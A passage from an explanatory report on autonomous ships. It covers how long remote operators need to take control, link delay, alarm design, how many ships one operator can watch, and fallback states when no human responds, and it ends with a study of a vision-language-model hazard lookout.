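| Sea, action at 2 miles | 3 miles | 3 min | 2 min | 90 s |
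| Harbour, action at 0.2 miles | 1 mile | 576 s at 5 knots | 288 s at 10 knots | 144 s at 20 knots |
| Harbour, action at 0.2 miles | 0.5 miles | 216 s | 108 s | 54 s |
| Harbour, action at 0.2 miles | 0.3 miles | 72 s | 36 s | 18 s |

Doubling the closing speed halves the operator's time. Halving the detection distance cuts it by more than half, because the action distance stays the same. At sea, if heavy rain reduces a sensor's range from six miles to three, the operator's time falls from eight minutes to two.

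Better detection, by contrast, gives remote operators more time. Fjørtoft and Rødseth point out that sensors on land along a fairway can contribute to the calculation, so a port could provide this extra time without changing the ship. In the harbour case, detecting the boat at one mile instead of half a mile would raise the time from 108 seconds to almost five minutes.

The eight minutes at sea are well over the two minutes that Fjørtoft and Rødseth allow a busy remote operator, but they are not enough for someone who may need ten minutes to wake up and reach the controls. The deadline has to exceed the response time, so for a sleeping crew that takes 20 minutes to respond, even detection at 12 miles would fall just short at a closing speed of 30 knots. Rødseth and Wennersberg think such a long deadline may be feasible on the open sea in fair weather, with a good long-range radar. Judging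 by the table, slower traffic would help too.

In harbour, whether an operator could act in time depends on which estimate of response time is right. An operator who needs two minutes would be 12 seconds late, whereas one who needs less than a minute would have time to spare. If the software also takes 20 seconds to confirm that the echo is a boat, that would use about 4 per cent of the available time at sea but nearly a fifth in harbour.

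The harbour deadline is shorter than 108 seconds, because TDL is the shortest time that any foreseeable event would leave. A boat could come out from behind a moored ship at 0.2 miles and leave the operator no time. This is a good reason to give a ship in confined waters an operator's full attention, as the imagined container ship's plan does in the fairway and on the coastal approach.

B ZERO's limits, which draw on professional experience, are a rough check on the sea case. The project calls an officer if the ship has to give way, the other vessel will pass within 1.5 miles, and the closest approach is no more than 12 minutes away. This happens to match the 12 minutes in the worked case. If the other vessel has to give way, the limit is 15 minutes, perhaps because the officer may have to wait to see whether it does. Ugé and Hochgeschurz present these values as preliminary, and the master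 may adjust many of the limits. They therefore reflect what a few experienced people considered prudent and do not prove that 12 minutes is enough.

### Acting in ample time

The action distance depends partly on the law. The Code requires autonomous ships to comply with the 1972 international collision regulations (COLREG). Under Rule 8, any action to avoid a collision must be positive and taken in ample time, if circumstances allow, and it must result in the ships passing at a safe distance. The rule doesn't specify distances or times, so the two miles and 0.2 miles above are judgements about what it requires in those waters.

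"Ample time" thus means different things in the two sets of rules. Under the Code, the operator should have ample time to understand the situation and assume control. Under Rule 8, the ship must act while there is still ample time before a collision. A designer can easily satisfy one requirement at the expense of the other. If the ship at sea waits until one mile instead of two, the operator gains two minutes, for a total of ten. But the officer on the other ship then sees no action for two more minutes, and may start a manoeuvre that conflicts with the autonomous ship's.

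It is safer to set the action distance first, based on Rule 8 and the ship's handling, and to give the operator only the time left before the ship reaches it. If that is too short, the designers should improve detection, reduce speed or put an operator on constant watch. Rule 8 already requires a vessel to slow down or stop if it needs more time to assess the situation. Under the Code, decisions to change course or speed should also be timely, but both the Code and Rule 8 leave the distance to the designers and the flag state.

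### Delay on the link

The distance a signal travels sets a minimum delay. A geostationary satellite, which stays above one point on the equator, is about 36,000 kilometres up. At the speed of light, a command takes at least 0.24 seconds to travel from shore to the satellite and down to the ship, and the picture showing its effect takes at least as long to return, so the operator sees the result almost half a second late at best. For a satellite in low orbit, at 550 kilometres, the minimum for both trips is less than a hundredth of a second. Mobile masts on the coast are so close that the distance adds almost no delay.

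Real delays are longer, because equipment has to compress the video, share the network with other users and pass the data on to the control room. The added delay depends on the provider, the location and network traffic, so a flag state can learn little about a particular ship from a typical figure for "satellite" or "mobile". The company should measure the full delay on its own route, from an event in front of the camera to the picture on the operator's screen, and from her command to when the rudder moves. It could do this during the first survey of the ship or ROC, which under the Code should already include tests of how the two work together.

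The effect of latency depends on what the operator is doing. When she steers directly, she repeatedly corrects the ship's movement from a delayed picture. At 10 knots, the ship travels about 2.6 metres in half a second, and that distance is rarely a problem in itself. But she may see the bow still swinging and add more rudder, then discover that her first order had been enough. Variable delays are worse than steady ones because she can't learn to allow for them.

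When she supervises, the software makes these small corrections on board, and the delay counts only once in each direction. Even a total delay of five seconds would take up about 1 per cent of the eight minutes at sea and 5 per cent of the 108 seconds in harbour. A link that is much too slow for steering through a fairway may therefore be adequate for supervision on the open sea.

Interruptions to the link are a more serious problem for a supervisor than latency. If the link fails for two minutes just as the ship sends an alert, the harbour deadline passes before the alert reaches the operator. At sea she would still have six minutes, but she would need to know that the alert was two minutes old. The alert should carry the time at which the ship sent it, and her screen should count down to the ship's deadline instead of counting up from when the alert arrived.

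III/17.2.3 sets no maximum latency, but III/17.2.8 calls for connectivity requirements for the different voyage phases and modes of operation. A company can therefore set a strict latency limit for direct steering, a looser one for supervision, and a separate limit on how long an interruption may last. Under III/17.2.9, the company should monitor the connection against these requirements and have measures ready in case performance drops, including a fallback where necessary.

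### Writing the limit down

The response deadline belongs in the ship's concept of operations because it depends on the ship's sensors, speed and handling. According to the IMO, the operational envelope should include the area of operation, its traffic and connectivity, and the limits for different modes during one voyage. The record attached to the ship's certificate summarises these by voyage phase and has a separate table of the conditions under which the ship enters each fallback state. An expired response deadline could be one of those conditions.

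An entry of "eight minutes" should also give the assumptions behind it, which in the sea case are detection at six miles, action at two miles and a closing speed of no more than 30 knots. If rain reduces detection to four miles, the time falls to four minutes, and the crew or the software can check the assumptions and find that the original figure no longer applies.

The maximum response time belongs in the ROC's record, because it depends on the people there and how many ships they oversee. It could go under operational limitations, for example as "two minutes, with no more than three ships per operator". The measured network latency can go in the space the record provides for it. With these two figures and the deadline, a flag state could add the latency to the response time, unless the company's figure already includes it, and compare the total with the deadline.

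*MASS operations in port calls* (Braga and Fjørtoft, 2025) includes both times in a sample formula for an operational envelope. Its example values for normal operation require a response time (TMR) of less than 20 seconds and a deadline (TDL) of less than 30 seconds. A maximum makes sense for the response time, but the deadline should have a minimum instead, since a longer deadline is safer. Read literally, the formula would accept a ship that can wait only five seconds for an operator who needs 19.

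## How long do people take to assume control?

An operator already at the controls may need around 20 seconds or more to take charge of a ship. A master called to the bridge typically needs about three minutes, and occasionally ten. Both figures come from small studies that measured different things, so a company can't simply copy one into the record of its ROC. Some of the studies also show that a quick response can be wrong.

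### At the controls

*Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (Wróbel, Formela and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies that suggest people take around 20 seconds or more to assume control. One is an experiment on highly automated inland vessels by Shyshova and colleagues (2024), who present their findings as first results. Such figures assume that the person is already in the control room. An operator who took around 20 seconds would be in time even in the harbour example.

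Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, fixed the time available and observed how well people coped. Their 32 participants, all gamers or navigators, monitored simulated vessels for 5 or 30 minutes before they had to intervene. They watched one vessel or three, had 20 or 60 seconds to act, and worked with or without a decision support system, which is software that helps the operator choose what to do. Each participant intervened twice, first in a handover, in which the automation detected a critical event and passed control to them, and then in a takeover, in which they had to notice the event themselves.

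Participants performed worse with three vessels than with one, worse with 20 seconds to intervene than with 60, and worse without decision support. Neither the gamers nor the navigators outperformed the other. The length of the monitoring period affected participants' boredom but had only a minor effect on how well they intervened.

The researchers set the limits of 20 and 60 seconds, so these times don't show how long an operator typically takes. Twenty seconds does seem tight, even for people who know they are in a test. The experiment is less informative about long watches, because half an hour is a small part of a shift. Handovers and takeovers are also hard to compare, because everyone did the handover first and had some practice before the takeover.

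### Judging the ship's own plan

Taking control quickly is of little use if the ship was already doing the right thing. In a Norwegian simulator experiment published in 2024, seven second-year deck officers supervised an 80-metre container ship in a fjord with busy ferry traffic. Each officer faced eight situations taken from real crossings. When the system notified the officer of a possible conflict, the officer entered the bridge and saw the planned manoeuvre as a dotted line on an electronic chart. The system started the turn one to two minutes after the notification.

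Some of the plans were dangerous or poor, and the officers were supposed to intervene only in those cases. Three experts had independently judged the right decision. The waiting time was a compromise. An earlier notification would have given the officers longer to think, but predicting traffic further ahead causes more false alarms and more missed conflicts.

In one situation, all seven officers rightly intervened. In another, five intervened although the experts considered it unnecessary, and two of those interventions brought the ship into a close-quarters situation with another vessel. Interviews afterwards showed that the officers had not noticed this and believed they had understood the traffic well.

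The officers also differed widely, with one intervening in seven of the eight situations and another in only two. The fastest intervention came after 15 seconds, but speed alone doesn't show that an officer was ready to respond correctly. A test that times operators only until they first press a button can therefore underestimate how long they take to respond correctly.

Seven officers are too few to establish an error rate. They had never worked with such a system, and the researchers chose difficult situations. The officers did well in simple traffic, where the reason for the ship's plan was obvious. That is more encouraging for the open sea, where most encounters are simple, than for the coastal approach.

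### Called to the bridge

Wróbel and colleagues used ordinary ships to study long response times. From the master's point of view, a conventional ship is autonomous while the officer of the watch runs the bridge. When the officer calls, the master has to find out what is wrong and take charge. A small crew on a MASS, who may rest until the software alerts them, would have to do the same.

In an online questionnaire, 47 master mariners said how long they needed to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. The average answer was 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances. The longest answers were 10 and 30 minutes. Experience made practically no difference to the times.

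The masters also described their most recent and most stressful emergencies. In the most recent, they needed 3.2 minutes on average and had 10.3 minutes available. In the most stressful, they needed 3.1 minutes and had 8.1. Masters apparently hurry to the bridge every time and find out how urgent the problem is when they get there.

On average, the masters had five minutes to spare even in the most stressful cases. But a master who needed ten minutes, the longest time reported, would have been almost two minutes late in a typical stressful emergency. A container ship at 18 knots travels three nautical miles in ten minutes.

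Only 37 of the 47 masters answered every question, and all of them relied on memory. It is also unclear whether their answers include the walk to the bridge. The question covered the time to get there, but the researchers later write that the answers do not account for it. Remote operators at a desk have no such walk, so they should be faster if the three minutes include it. Otherwise, understanding the situation alone takes about three minutes, and moving the job ashore would save none of that time.

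### Why the answers range from seconds to minutes

The studies started and stopped the clock at different points:

| Study | Where the person starts | What the time refers to | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shyshova and colleagues, as cited by Wróbel and colleagues | In the control room | Taking control of an inland vessel | Around 20 seconds or more |
| Veitch and colleagues | Monitoring one or three simulated vessels | Time allowed for dealing with a critical event | Worse at 20 seconds than at 60 |
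| Norwegian simulator experiment | Away from the bridge | Time between the notification and the ship's manoeuvre | Good decisions in simple traffic, uneven ones in complex traffic |
| Wróbel and colleagues | Anywhere on board | From the call until ready to decide | 2.9 minutes on average in emergencies, 10 at most |

Much of the difference depends on what counts as assuming control. An operator first presses the override button, and may then give a sensible first order, such as slowing down, before she has identified every vessel on the radar. The masters' answers refer to a later point, when they understood enough to make the necessary decisions.

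Simulators and surveys also err in different ways. Participants in an experiment expect something to happen, which probably makes them more alert than an operator after many uneventful nights. However, car drivers have responded faster on real roads than in simulators, and faster still after several rides. Survey answers come from real emergencies, but few people time their response during an emergency.

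A company that tests its own operators could avoid some of this confusion by recording when each operator acknowledges the alert, when she gives her first order, and when she can correctly describe the situation and what she intends to do. It should compare the last of these times with the ship's response deadline. It should also report the slowest results as well as the average, and state how many ships each operator was watching.

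### Why people respond late or wrongly

An operator with nothing to do for hours gradually loses track of her ships. Porathe (2023), in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, calls this being out of the loop. It does no harm while the automation works well, but in a situation the automation was not built for, the operator may fail to detect the problem, misread it or intervene too late. Porathe thinks an officer who has followed a situation from the bridge could be ready within seconds, while an operator busy with another vessel would more likely need minutes.

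Distance makes it harder for operators to catch up with what is happening on a ship. In the doctoral thesis *Investigating decision-making in human-machine teams*, Lynch points out that remote operators lack the physical cues they would have on board and depend more on their equipment. *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* describes trials in which six people monitored simulated unmanned cargo ships from a prototype control station. The results suggest that such problems can persist even in systems built from reliable components, partly because of the limits of human perception.

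*Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) covers 100 studies and concludes that operators' unsafe actions are concentrated in handovers of control and emergencies.

An operator who rarely has to intervene gets little practice at handling ships. Porathe doubts that people who have long since lost the skill could manoeuvre a ship entirely by hand. He suggests letting them enter a heading and speed, or drag points of the route across a chart, with a joystick for emergencies. This seems sensible, because the operator can then concentrate on where the ship should go while the software controls the rudder and engine.

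Intervening within a minute in a simulator tests only part of the operator's job, so the gamers' results don't show that seafaring skill is unnecessary. The operator may also have to recognise that a fishing boat is towing a net, or guess what a hesitant ferry captain will do next.

Under II/14.4.2 of the MASS Code, remote operators should meet at least the qualification requirements of the STCW Convention, complete additional training in remote operations, and demonstrate that they can do the work. But II/14.5.1 allows a flag state to count remote experience as sea service when an operator renews a certificate. An officer could therefore stay qualified for years without returning to a ship. If she spent those years mostly on uneventful supervision, the certificate would be poor evidence that she could still handle an emergency. Regular simulator tests would be better evidence, and a flag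 state could make them a condition of renewal.

In *Investigating the Impact of Day-Night Conditions and Time Progression on the Fatigue* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2023), six postgraduate navigation students remotely operated a simulated container ship for four hours in the morning and, on another day, four hours in the evening. On a nine-point sleepiness scale, they averaged 2.9 in the morning and 4.7 in the evening. Sleepiness peaked after about an hour and a half by day and two hours at night, then levelled off. Their average reaction to a sound slowed from 475 to 536 milliseconds, but their reaction in the simplest visual test did not change significantly.

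A delay of 61 milliseconds hardly matters to an operator who has minutes to respond. Sleepiness becomes dangerous if she misses the alert or misjudges the traffic, and a reaction test cannot measure either. The experiment may also understate the problem, because the evening session ended at 11 p.m., before the hours when people are usually sleepiest, and the students stopped every 25 minutes for a test in another room. An operator on a quiet night watch would not have those interruptions.

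The IMO asks for crew levels that take account of fatigue and allow enough rest, and for watch duties that keep people attentive (II/14.3.4). Porathe proposes doing this by scheduling shifts that alternate between open-sea passages with several ships and port entrances or narrow waters with fewer. Each period would have its own "operator readiness level", based on how long the operator may need to respond. The automation could then alert the operator earlier during a quiet watch with six ships than during a port entrance with one.

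In an alarm flood, so many alerts sound at once that the operator cannot tell which one matters. People also learn to dismiss alerts that repeatedly turn out to be harmless. On 23 March 2019, the generators of the cruise ship Viking Sky registered 18 low-oil alarms between five and nine in the morning. The crew acknowledged each one, and each cleared within seconds. That afternoon, in a storm off the Norwegian coast, the generators shut down automatically and the ship lost all propulsion, with 1,373 people aboard. It drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding before the crew restarted the engines.

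Porathe, who pieced these events together from interim reports and press coverage, presumes that the crew did not realise the warnings could lead to a sudden shutdown. An alert reading "generators may stop in rough seas" would have given the crew a reason to wait in sheltered water, whereas "low oil level" only describes a fault.

The masters who answered Wróbel and colleagues had a similar complaint about alarms. In their most stressful emergencies, 27 of 37 considered the verbal handover from the watch officer effective, but only 18 considered the bridge alarms effective, and 11 called them ineffective. A remote operator of an uncrewed ship will usually have only the alarms, since no officer is aboard to explain what happened.

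### Displays and alerts that save time

The decision support system tested by Veitch and colleagues has the best evidence of any proposed remedy, because they compared people who had it with people who did not, whereas most other proposals are still designs.

Porathe sketches a screen for an operator who has just answered an alert. An icon shows the kind of situation, such as another vessel approaching on the port bow, and the colour of its border indicates whether she needs to act. The screen also shows the weather, the relevant collision rule, and the ship's intended action, with a countdown to when it will begin. She can choose another course with a click. The design addresses the slowest part of the response, understanding the situation. A company could have it built with existing technology.

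Any such display depends on the same automation that the operator is supposed to check. If the software has misidentified a tug and its tow as two separate vessels, the screen will explain the situation clearly but wrongly. Porathe accepts that the automation will not interpret every situation correctly. The operator therefore still needs the camera and radar pictures beside the summary, and enough time to look at them.

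In the Norwegian experiment, the display showed the planned route but not the reasons for it, and the officers who felt that they understood the system's reasoning made no better decisions than the others. The researchers suggest also showing which vessels the system has detected, or a fast-forward view of what it predicts will happen. They could test this by running the same situations with and without the extra information, including some in which the system has failed to detect a ship. An operator who can see that a ferry is missing from the list of detected vessels has a good reason to intervene, whereas without the list she would have to infer the mistake from the planned route.

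Warnings in stages might ease the conflict between early and accurate alerts. *Three-Stage Predictive Warning System for Human Takeover in Automated Inland Vessels* (Hornig, 2024) applies this idea to inland shipping. An early stage could prompt the operator to look at a ship without asking her to act. She would lose half a minute if the danger passed, but if it grew, she would already know the situation when the final alert sounded. Staged warnings also mean more alerts, which could become a serious problem in a centre with many ships.

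Zhang and colleagues go further and propose displays that adapt to the operator. The system would estimate her mental state while she works and use that estimate to select what to explain and when. This might prevent overload, but if the estimate is wrong, the display could leave out something she needs. With a fixed display, an operator always knows where to look.

The Code's chapter on alerts supports several of these ideas without prescribing a design. Under II/13.3.3, an alert should give operators enough information to understand the consequences of a situation and decide what to do. The Viking Sky's crew appear to have lacked this information. The system should also keep the number of alerts low, especially high-priority ones, and help people judge which is most urgent. The master should receive alerts at all times. Only the operator in charge of a task should be able to silence its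 alerts, so that a colleague can't switch off a warning the operator hasn't seen.

These provisions would be easier to enforce if companies had to count alerts. A flag state could ask how many alerts an operator receives in the average hour and the worst hour of a trial, and how many required action. If nine out of ten required no action, the operator would have good reason to take the tenth less seriously, even if it was well worded.

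### When one operator relieves another

Control also passes between people, at the end of a shift or when one ROC transfers a ship to another. The Code covers this separately from handovers by the automation. A new master should have "sufficient time, resources and procedures" to become aware of the situation and fully familiar with the ship before assuming responsibility (II/14.2.1.15). The same applies to a remote operator who takes over a watch.

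A planned change of shift should be much easier than an emergency, because the outgoing operator can stay until her replacement is ready. But the handover takes longer with more ships. If the replacement needs five minutes for each, six ships take half an hour, and both operators have to be on duty throughout. A company that schedules shifts back to back leaves no time for this. Companies would also be wise to avoid changing shifts while any ship is entering port.

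For ships that still carry people, the Code adds that the master should be on board. Crew and remote operators should train together for emergencies and system failures (II/14.4.1). These drills would be a good opportunity to measure response times, provided the company doesn't announce exactly when the alarm will sound, since operators who know the time will be at their desks waiting for it.

### How many ships can one person watch?

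MUNIN, one of the first research projects on autonomous ships, envisaged one operator for six ships on the open ocean, according to Porathe, who took part in it. The operator would have fewer ships in complex waters, and probably only one during mooring. The project did not test the figure of six conclusively. It ran scenario trials with four master mariners and a ship engineer to find human-factor problems, not to measure how many ships one person can handle.

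*Situation Awareness in Remote Operation of Autonomous Ships* mentions an aim of up to ten ships per operator and warns that this would challenge human limits. The evidence so far favours smaller numbers. In the experiment by Veitch and colleagues, performance fell with three vessels, and the Norwegian approval for Massterly allows two.

A simple calculation shows where the difficulty lies. Suppose that an operator watches six ships, that each asks for help once every 12 hours on average, and that she needs 10 minutes to deal with each request. While she is helping one ship, any of the other five may call. If the requests are independent of one another, the probability that at least one does so is

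P = 1 − e^(−(n − 1) × h ÷ T)

where n is the number of ships, h is the handling time and T is the average time between requests from one ship. With five other ships, 10 minutes and 720 minutes, the exponent is −0.069 and the probability is about 7 per cent. The six ships make 12 requests a day between them, so a second request would arrive during an intervention on most days.

The result is sensitive to all three assumptions:

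| Ships per operator | One request per 12 hours, 10 minutes each | One request per 12 hours, 30 minutes each | One request per 2 hours, 10 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 4% | 8% |
| 3 | 3% | 8% | 15% |
| 6 | 7% | 19% | 34% |
| 10 | 12% | 31% | 53% |

An overlap is not always dangerous, because the second ship may be able to wait. If that ship has the eight-minute deadline of the earlier open-sea example, and the operator needs two minutes to get ready once she is free, she will be late for any request that arrives during the first four minutes of her work on the first ship. With six ships, this would happen in just under 3 per cent of interventions, or about once every three days. In harbour, where the ship can wait only 108 seconds, almost any overlap would make her late.

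Most requests will be less urgent than that, so the calculation overstates the danger in calm conditions. But it understates the danger when one event affects many ships, because their requests are then no longer independent and a second call during the first intervention is close to certain. Ships in the same storm will reach their wind or visibility limits at about the same time. A satellite failure can cut off the whole fleet at once, and a faulty software update can produce the same false alarm on every ship that received it.

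The Code partly accounts for this. Abnormal conditions that affect more than one ship should count as alarms (II/13.4.4), and dedicated operators should be able to take control of a ship for the duration of an emergency (II/13.4.3). Someone else then has to watch the remaining ships. The Code does not specify how many spare operators a ROC needs or how quickly they should be at their desks.

Sharing the work between operators is the most promising way to reduce overlaps. If two operators look after 12 ships together, and either can answer any request, the probability that both are busy when a request arrives is only about 1 per cent under the same assumptions. However, each operator has to keep track of 12 ships instead of six and will know each one less well. Sharing also helps little when a storm affects half the fleet.

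The six ships in this example occupy the operator for only two hours out of every 24, so her average workload isn't the problem. Adding ships would keep her busier and perhaps more alert, but it would also make the bad hours worse. Other duties could relieve the boredom without this disadvantage, as long as she can drop them immediately.

A flag state should therefore judge a proposed number of ships per operator by the worst hour the company can reasonably expect. The company could run a simulated watch in which nothing happens for three hours and then alerts arrive from three of the six ships within ten minutes, one of them misleading. If the operators cannot meet every deadline, the company needs fewer ships per operator, longer warnings or a second operator on call. It should repeat the test for each phase of the voyage, since a number safe on the open sea may be too high near the coast.

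## What should the ship do while no human has responded?

If an operator doesn't answer an alert in time, because she is busy with another ship or the link has failed, the ship has to act without her. Even keeping its course and speed counts as acting, and may be wrong. The designers therefore have to decide in advance what the ship will do and for how long.

Designers of automated cars have the same problem. Fjørtoft and Rødseth cite a 2019 critique by Inagaki and Sheridan, who wanted the standard scale of car automation to state explicitly that the automation brings the car to a "minimum risk condition" if the driver fails to respond. Fjørtoft and Rødseth use the same term for a ship's fallback state, preferring it to "fail to safe" because nobody can always guarantee the ship's safety.

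### From normal operation to a contingency plan

Suppose the imagined container ship has two radars and one fails on the open sea. The failed radar is outside its operational design domain, but the ship can still navigate with the other radar and its cameras. Under II/8.3.3 of the MASS Code, this is a degraded state. It still counts as normal operation, because the ship as a whole remains within its operational envelope.

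Then fog makes the cameras useless. If the envelope requires two independent ways of detecting other vessels, the ship has left it and should enter a predefined fallback state (II/8.4.1), such as sailing slowly to a quiet waiting area. In that state, it should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment. Designers also have to define how the ship recovers, and a flag state should be able to test the whole response.

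If the engine fails on the way to the waiting area, the ship can't complete its fallback. Under II/8.5, the ship should then follow a contingency plan, which might be to anchor and send for a tug. The company should prepare these plans for emergencies that involve both the ship and the ROC, with procedures for getting help from shore. A ship that has left its envelope without reaching a fallback state may be in what the IMO calls an "unsafe state", in which the problem could directly cause an accident.

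The Code is not entirely consistent in how it uses "fallback state" and "degraded state". Under II/9.6.2, a system that continues at reduced performance after a failure is in a fallback state, but under II/8.3.3 it would often be in a degraded state. The company should define the boundary between them in its concept of operations, because a fallback changes what the ship does and a degraded state may not.

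The ship should notify its crew and remote operators when it enters a fallback state and while it remains there (II/8.4.5). It should also sound an alert if it has left its envelope and can't enter a fallback state. If the link is lost, neither message reaches the shore. The operator then has to notice that the ship has stopped communicating and work out what it is doing from the fallback table in the ship's record, which lists the planned responses and their order. A copy of this record should accompany the ROC's certificate, but it would be more useful on the operator's screen.

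Depending on the risk assessment, a ship may need more than one independent fallback at any time (II/8.4.4). A ship cannot anchor in very deep water or hold position without power. Two fallbacks that both need the main engine are not independent, because one breakdown would disable both. II/7.9 therefore covers both single failures and foreseeable events that affect several systems at once.

### Six possible actions

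Each of the usual candidates is sensible in some places and dangerous in others:

| Action | Where it is reasonably safe | Where it creates a hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Open water, with no ship close behind | In a busy lane, or in wind and current that a slow ship can't steer against |
| Hold position | Calm, open water, with thrusters strong enough to keep the ship in place | In a traffic lane, near a fire, or after a loss of power |
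| Continue on a safe track | Clear water ahead, with sensors and steering working | On a route that soon needs human judgement, or after a fault that may hide other vessels |
| Turn back | Just after leaving sheltered water, with room to turn | In a one-way lane or narrow channel, or with worse weather behind |
| Anchor | Moderate depth, firm seabed, low speed and room to swing | In a fairway, over cables or pipelines, in deep water or a storm |
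| Drift | Far from land and traffic, in mild weather | With wind or current towards the shore, or in heavy seas |

Slowing down is often the best first step because it gives everyone more time. In the earlier open-sea example, a human had eight minutes to respond at a combined speed of 30 knots. If the autonomous ship was travelling at 15 knots and slowed to five, the human would have 12 minutes, ignoring the time it takes to slow down. But COLREG sometimes requires a ship to keep its course and speed so that another can pass around it. Slowing down then could spoil the other ship's manoeuvre.

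Turning back changes the voyage plan, so the master has to approve the return route before departure, or at least before the ship reaches the stretch where it might need that route.

Anchoring holds the ship in place without using the engine. Under III/23.2.5, the ship should be able to release its anchor autonomously or on a remote command during a fallback or emergency. Under COLREG, ships are to avoid anchoring in narrow channels and, as far as practicable, in traffic separation schemes, where ships going in opposite directions keep to separate lanes. In an emergency, anchoring there may still be the least bad option.

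A drifting ship is safe only while it has room to drift. A ship three nautical miles from shore, drifting towards land at two knots, will run aground in 90 minutes, or sooner if there are rocks on the way. If the nearest tug is two hours away, drifting is not an adequate fallback. The Viking Sky nearly ran aground this way, even with a full crew aboard to restart the engines.

### Why a ship can't just stop

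A ship cannot pull over and stay where it is, as a broken-down car can. It has no brakes, and a large ship may travel many times its own length before it stops. As it slows, less water flows past the rudder, so it becomes harder to steer. Once stopped, it drifts with the wind and current unless an anchor or suitable thrusters hold it in place. In a busy lane, other vessels then have to steer around it, which may put them in one another's way.

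The right fallback therefore changes during the voyage. On the open sea, the container ship might continue on its track and later drift, while on the coastal approach it might head for an anchorage. Designers should also mark the last point where the ship can wait before entering a strait or harbour. If its link is unreliable at that point, the ship should stay outside, because it will have fewer options once inside.

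### How other ships learn what is wrong

II/8.4.5 covers only the ship's own crew and operators. Other vessels depend mainly on the signals in COLREG. A ship is "not under command" if exceptional circumstances prevent it from manoeuvring as the rules require. It shows two red lights, one above the other, or two black balls by day. In fog it sounds one long blast followed by two short ones, at least every two minutes. Other power-driven vessels must keep out of its way. The ship can also broadcast this status by radio, along with its identity and position, over the automatic identification system (AIS).

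A lost link does not by itself justify this signal. If the software can still steer and avoid collisions, the ship can manoeuvre and still has to give way. A ship that shows the two red lights while it manoeuvres normally would confuse everyone around it. The same applies to a ship that drifts by choice with a working engine. Under II/8.1.1, a MASS has no privilege over conventional ships, so an owner can't use the signal to get right of way whenever the control room is slow.

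The "not under command" signal fits better if a remotely controlled ship loses its link and has no software ready to take over, because nobody can then steer it. Approaching ships need to know that it can't avoid them, whoever is to blame, even if a foreseeable dropout is arguably not an "exceptional circumstance". An uncrewed ship also needs machinery to hoist the signal's black balls.

Between these cases, COLREG has no special signal for a ship that can manoeuvre but has lost its supervisor. A short AIS text such as "no contact with control centre, proceeding north at 8 knots" would let other officers know what to expect. Internationally agreed wording would help, because an officer on a busy bridge has little time to interpret an improvised message.

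### A lost link in a busy strait

Under the Code, designers should expect the link to be lost at times. Connectivity should keep its full capacity after any single failure (III/17.2.5), and if capacity drops, the most important data should take priority (III/17.2.7). The Code provides for a fallback "when necessary" (III/17.2.9), so the company has to define when that is. The machinery should also be able to cope without a connection.

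In Fjørtoft and Rødseth's scheme, a ship that has lost contact enters a minimum risk condition when it also needs the operator. A ship alone on the open sea could therefore sail on without a link. This is reasonable for a while, but the longer it lasts, the harder it is to reconcile with II/8.7.2, under which people should always be able to take over. In a busy strait the ship will probably need help soon, so it makes sense to act earlier.

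Suppose that the container ship is heading north through such a strait at 12 knots, in a one-way lane, and the software is steering. The company allows interruptions of up to two minutes there. All the figures in this example are invented:

| Time since last contact | What the ship does | State |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Tries its backup link and stops overtaking | Degraded |
| 2 minutes | Slows to 8 knots, stays in its lane and broadcasts its intentions | First fallback |
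| 47 minutes | Leaves the lane and anchors in an approved waiting area | Second fallback |

During the two minutes, the ship travels 0.4 nautical miles. A much shorter timer would make it slow down for every brief dropout and surprise the crews behind it, while a much longer one would leave it unsupervised in heavy traffic. When the first fallback begins, the waiting area is six nautical miles ahead, and the ship needs 45 minutes to reach it at 8 knots. Stopping in the lane would be quicker but would obstruct other ships.

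The timer applies only while the software can handle the situation. If fishing boats block the lane 30 seconds into the wait, the ship should not keep waiting for an operator who can't answer. It should immediately slow to the lowest speed at which it can still steer and, if there is room, move towards the edge of the lane. If the steering then fails, the ship follows its contingency plan, showing that it is not under command and anchoring if the depth allows.

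The operator can still help without the link. She knows from the record what the ship should be doing, and she can telephone the vessel traffic service, the shore station that monitors the strait by radar. Its staff can check whether the ship has slowed down and warn other ships by radio. The company should arrange this beforehand, so that she doesn't have to explain the ship's fallback plan for the first time during an emergency.

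A two-minute timer would be far too long under remote control, where nobody steers after the link breaks. At 10 knots, the ship would travel about 620 metres unsteered, nearly five times its length. Even with a ten-second timer, it would travel 50 metres. Software must therefore track the traffic while the remote operator is steering, so that it can take over at once.

Contact returns after 20 minutes, when the ship is still in its lane. The operator should not regain control automatically, because her picture of the traffic is out of date. Recovery might go as follows:

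1. The ship discards any commands from before the interruption. An order to turn to starboard could be dangerous 20 minutes later.
2. It sends its position, the state of its equipment and a record of what it has done, and continues its fallback in the meantime.
3. The operator studies the traffic and confirms that she is ready to take responsibility. The displays on the ship and ashore then show that she is in control.
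4. Once the link has been stable for several minutes, she and the master decide whether to resume the voyage.

Without the last step, a link that keeps failing could make the ship speed up and slow down repeatedly. If the company suspects an attack, it also has to verify that the restored connection is secure before anyone uses it. A test of the fallback should cover both the slowdown after the link is cut and the recovery.

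### Can software recognise a hazard nobody planned for?

A fallback chosen in advance may not fit the situation the ship meets. A flag on a buoy can mean divers are underwater, but radar shows only the buoy. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models on the bridge*, tested whether vision-language models could recognise such hazards and choose a cautious manoeuvre to follow until an operator takes over. These models learn from vast numbers of images and texts and can describe a picture or answer questions about it.

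The system, called Semantic Lookout, runs on a five-metre research boat:

1. After an alert, software takes one picture from the forward camera and marks which parts of it are water.
2. It draws short, straight paths ahead of the boat and discards any that come too close to something other than water. Up to 15 numbered paths remain, and number 0 means holding position.
3. The model receives the picture and returns a short description of the hazard, the reason it matters, and one number. Its instructions are to prefer 0 if it is uncertain.
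4. The boat follows the chosen path at one knot until the operator takes over with a joystick or the alert clears.

The boat holds position and notifies the ROC if the model's output arrives too late or in the wrong format, or if no path is clear.

The researchers used 40 harbour scenes, ten each with a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. They photographed the flags and the people but added the fires and signs with image-editing software. Each model saw every scene three times. Another language model then compared its descriptions with human-written answers and gave a score between 0 and 1:

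Awareness = 0.5 × hazard + 0.25 × implication + 0.25 × action

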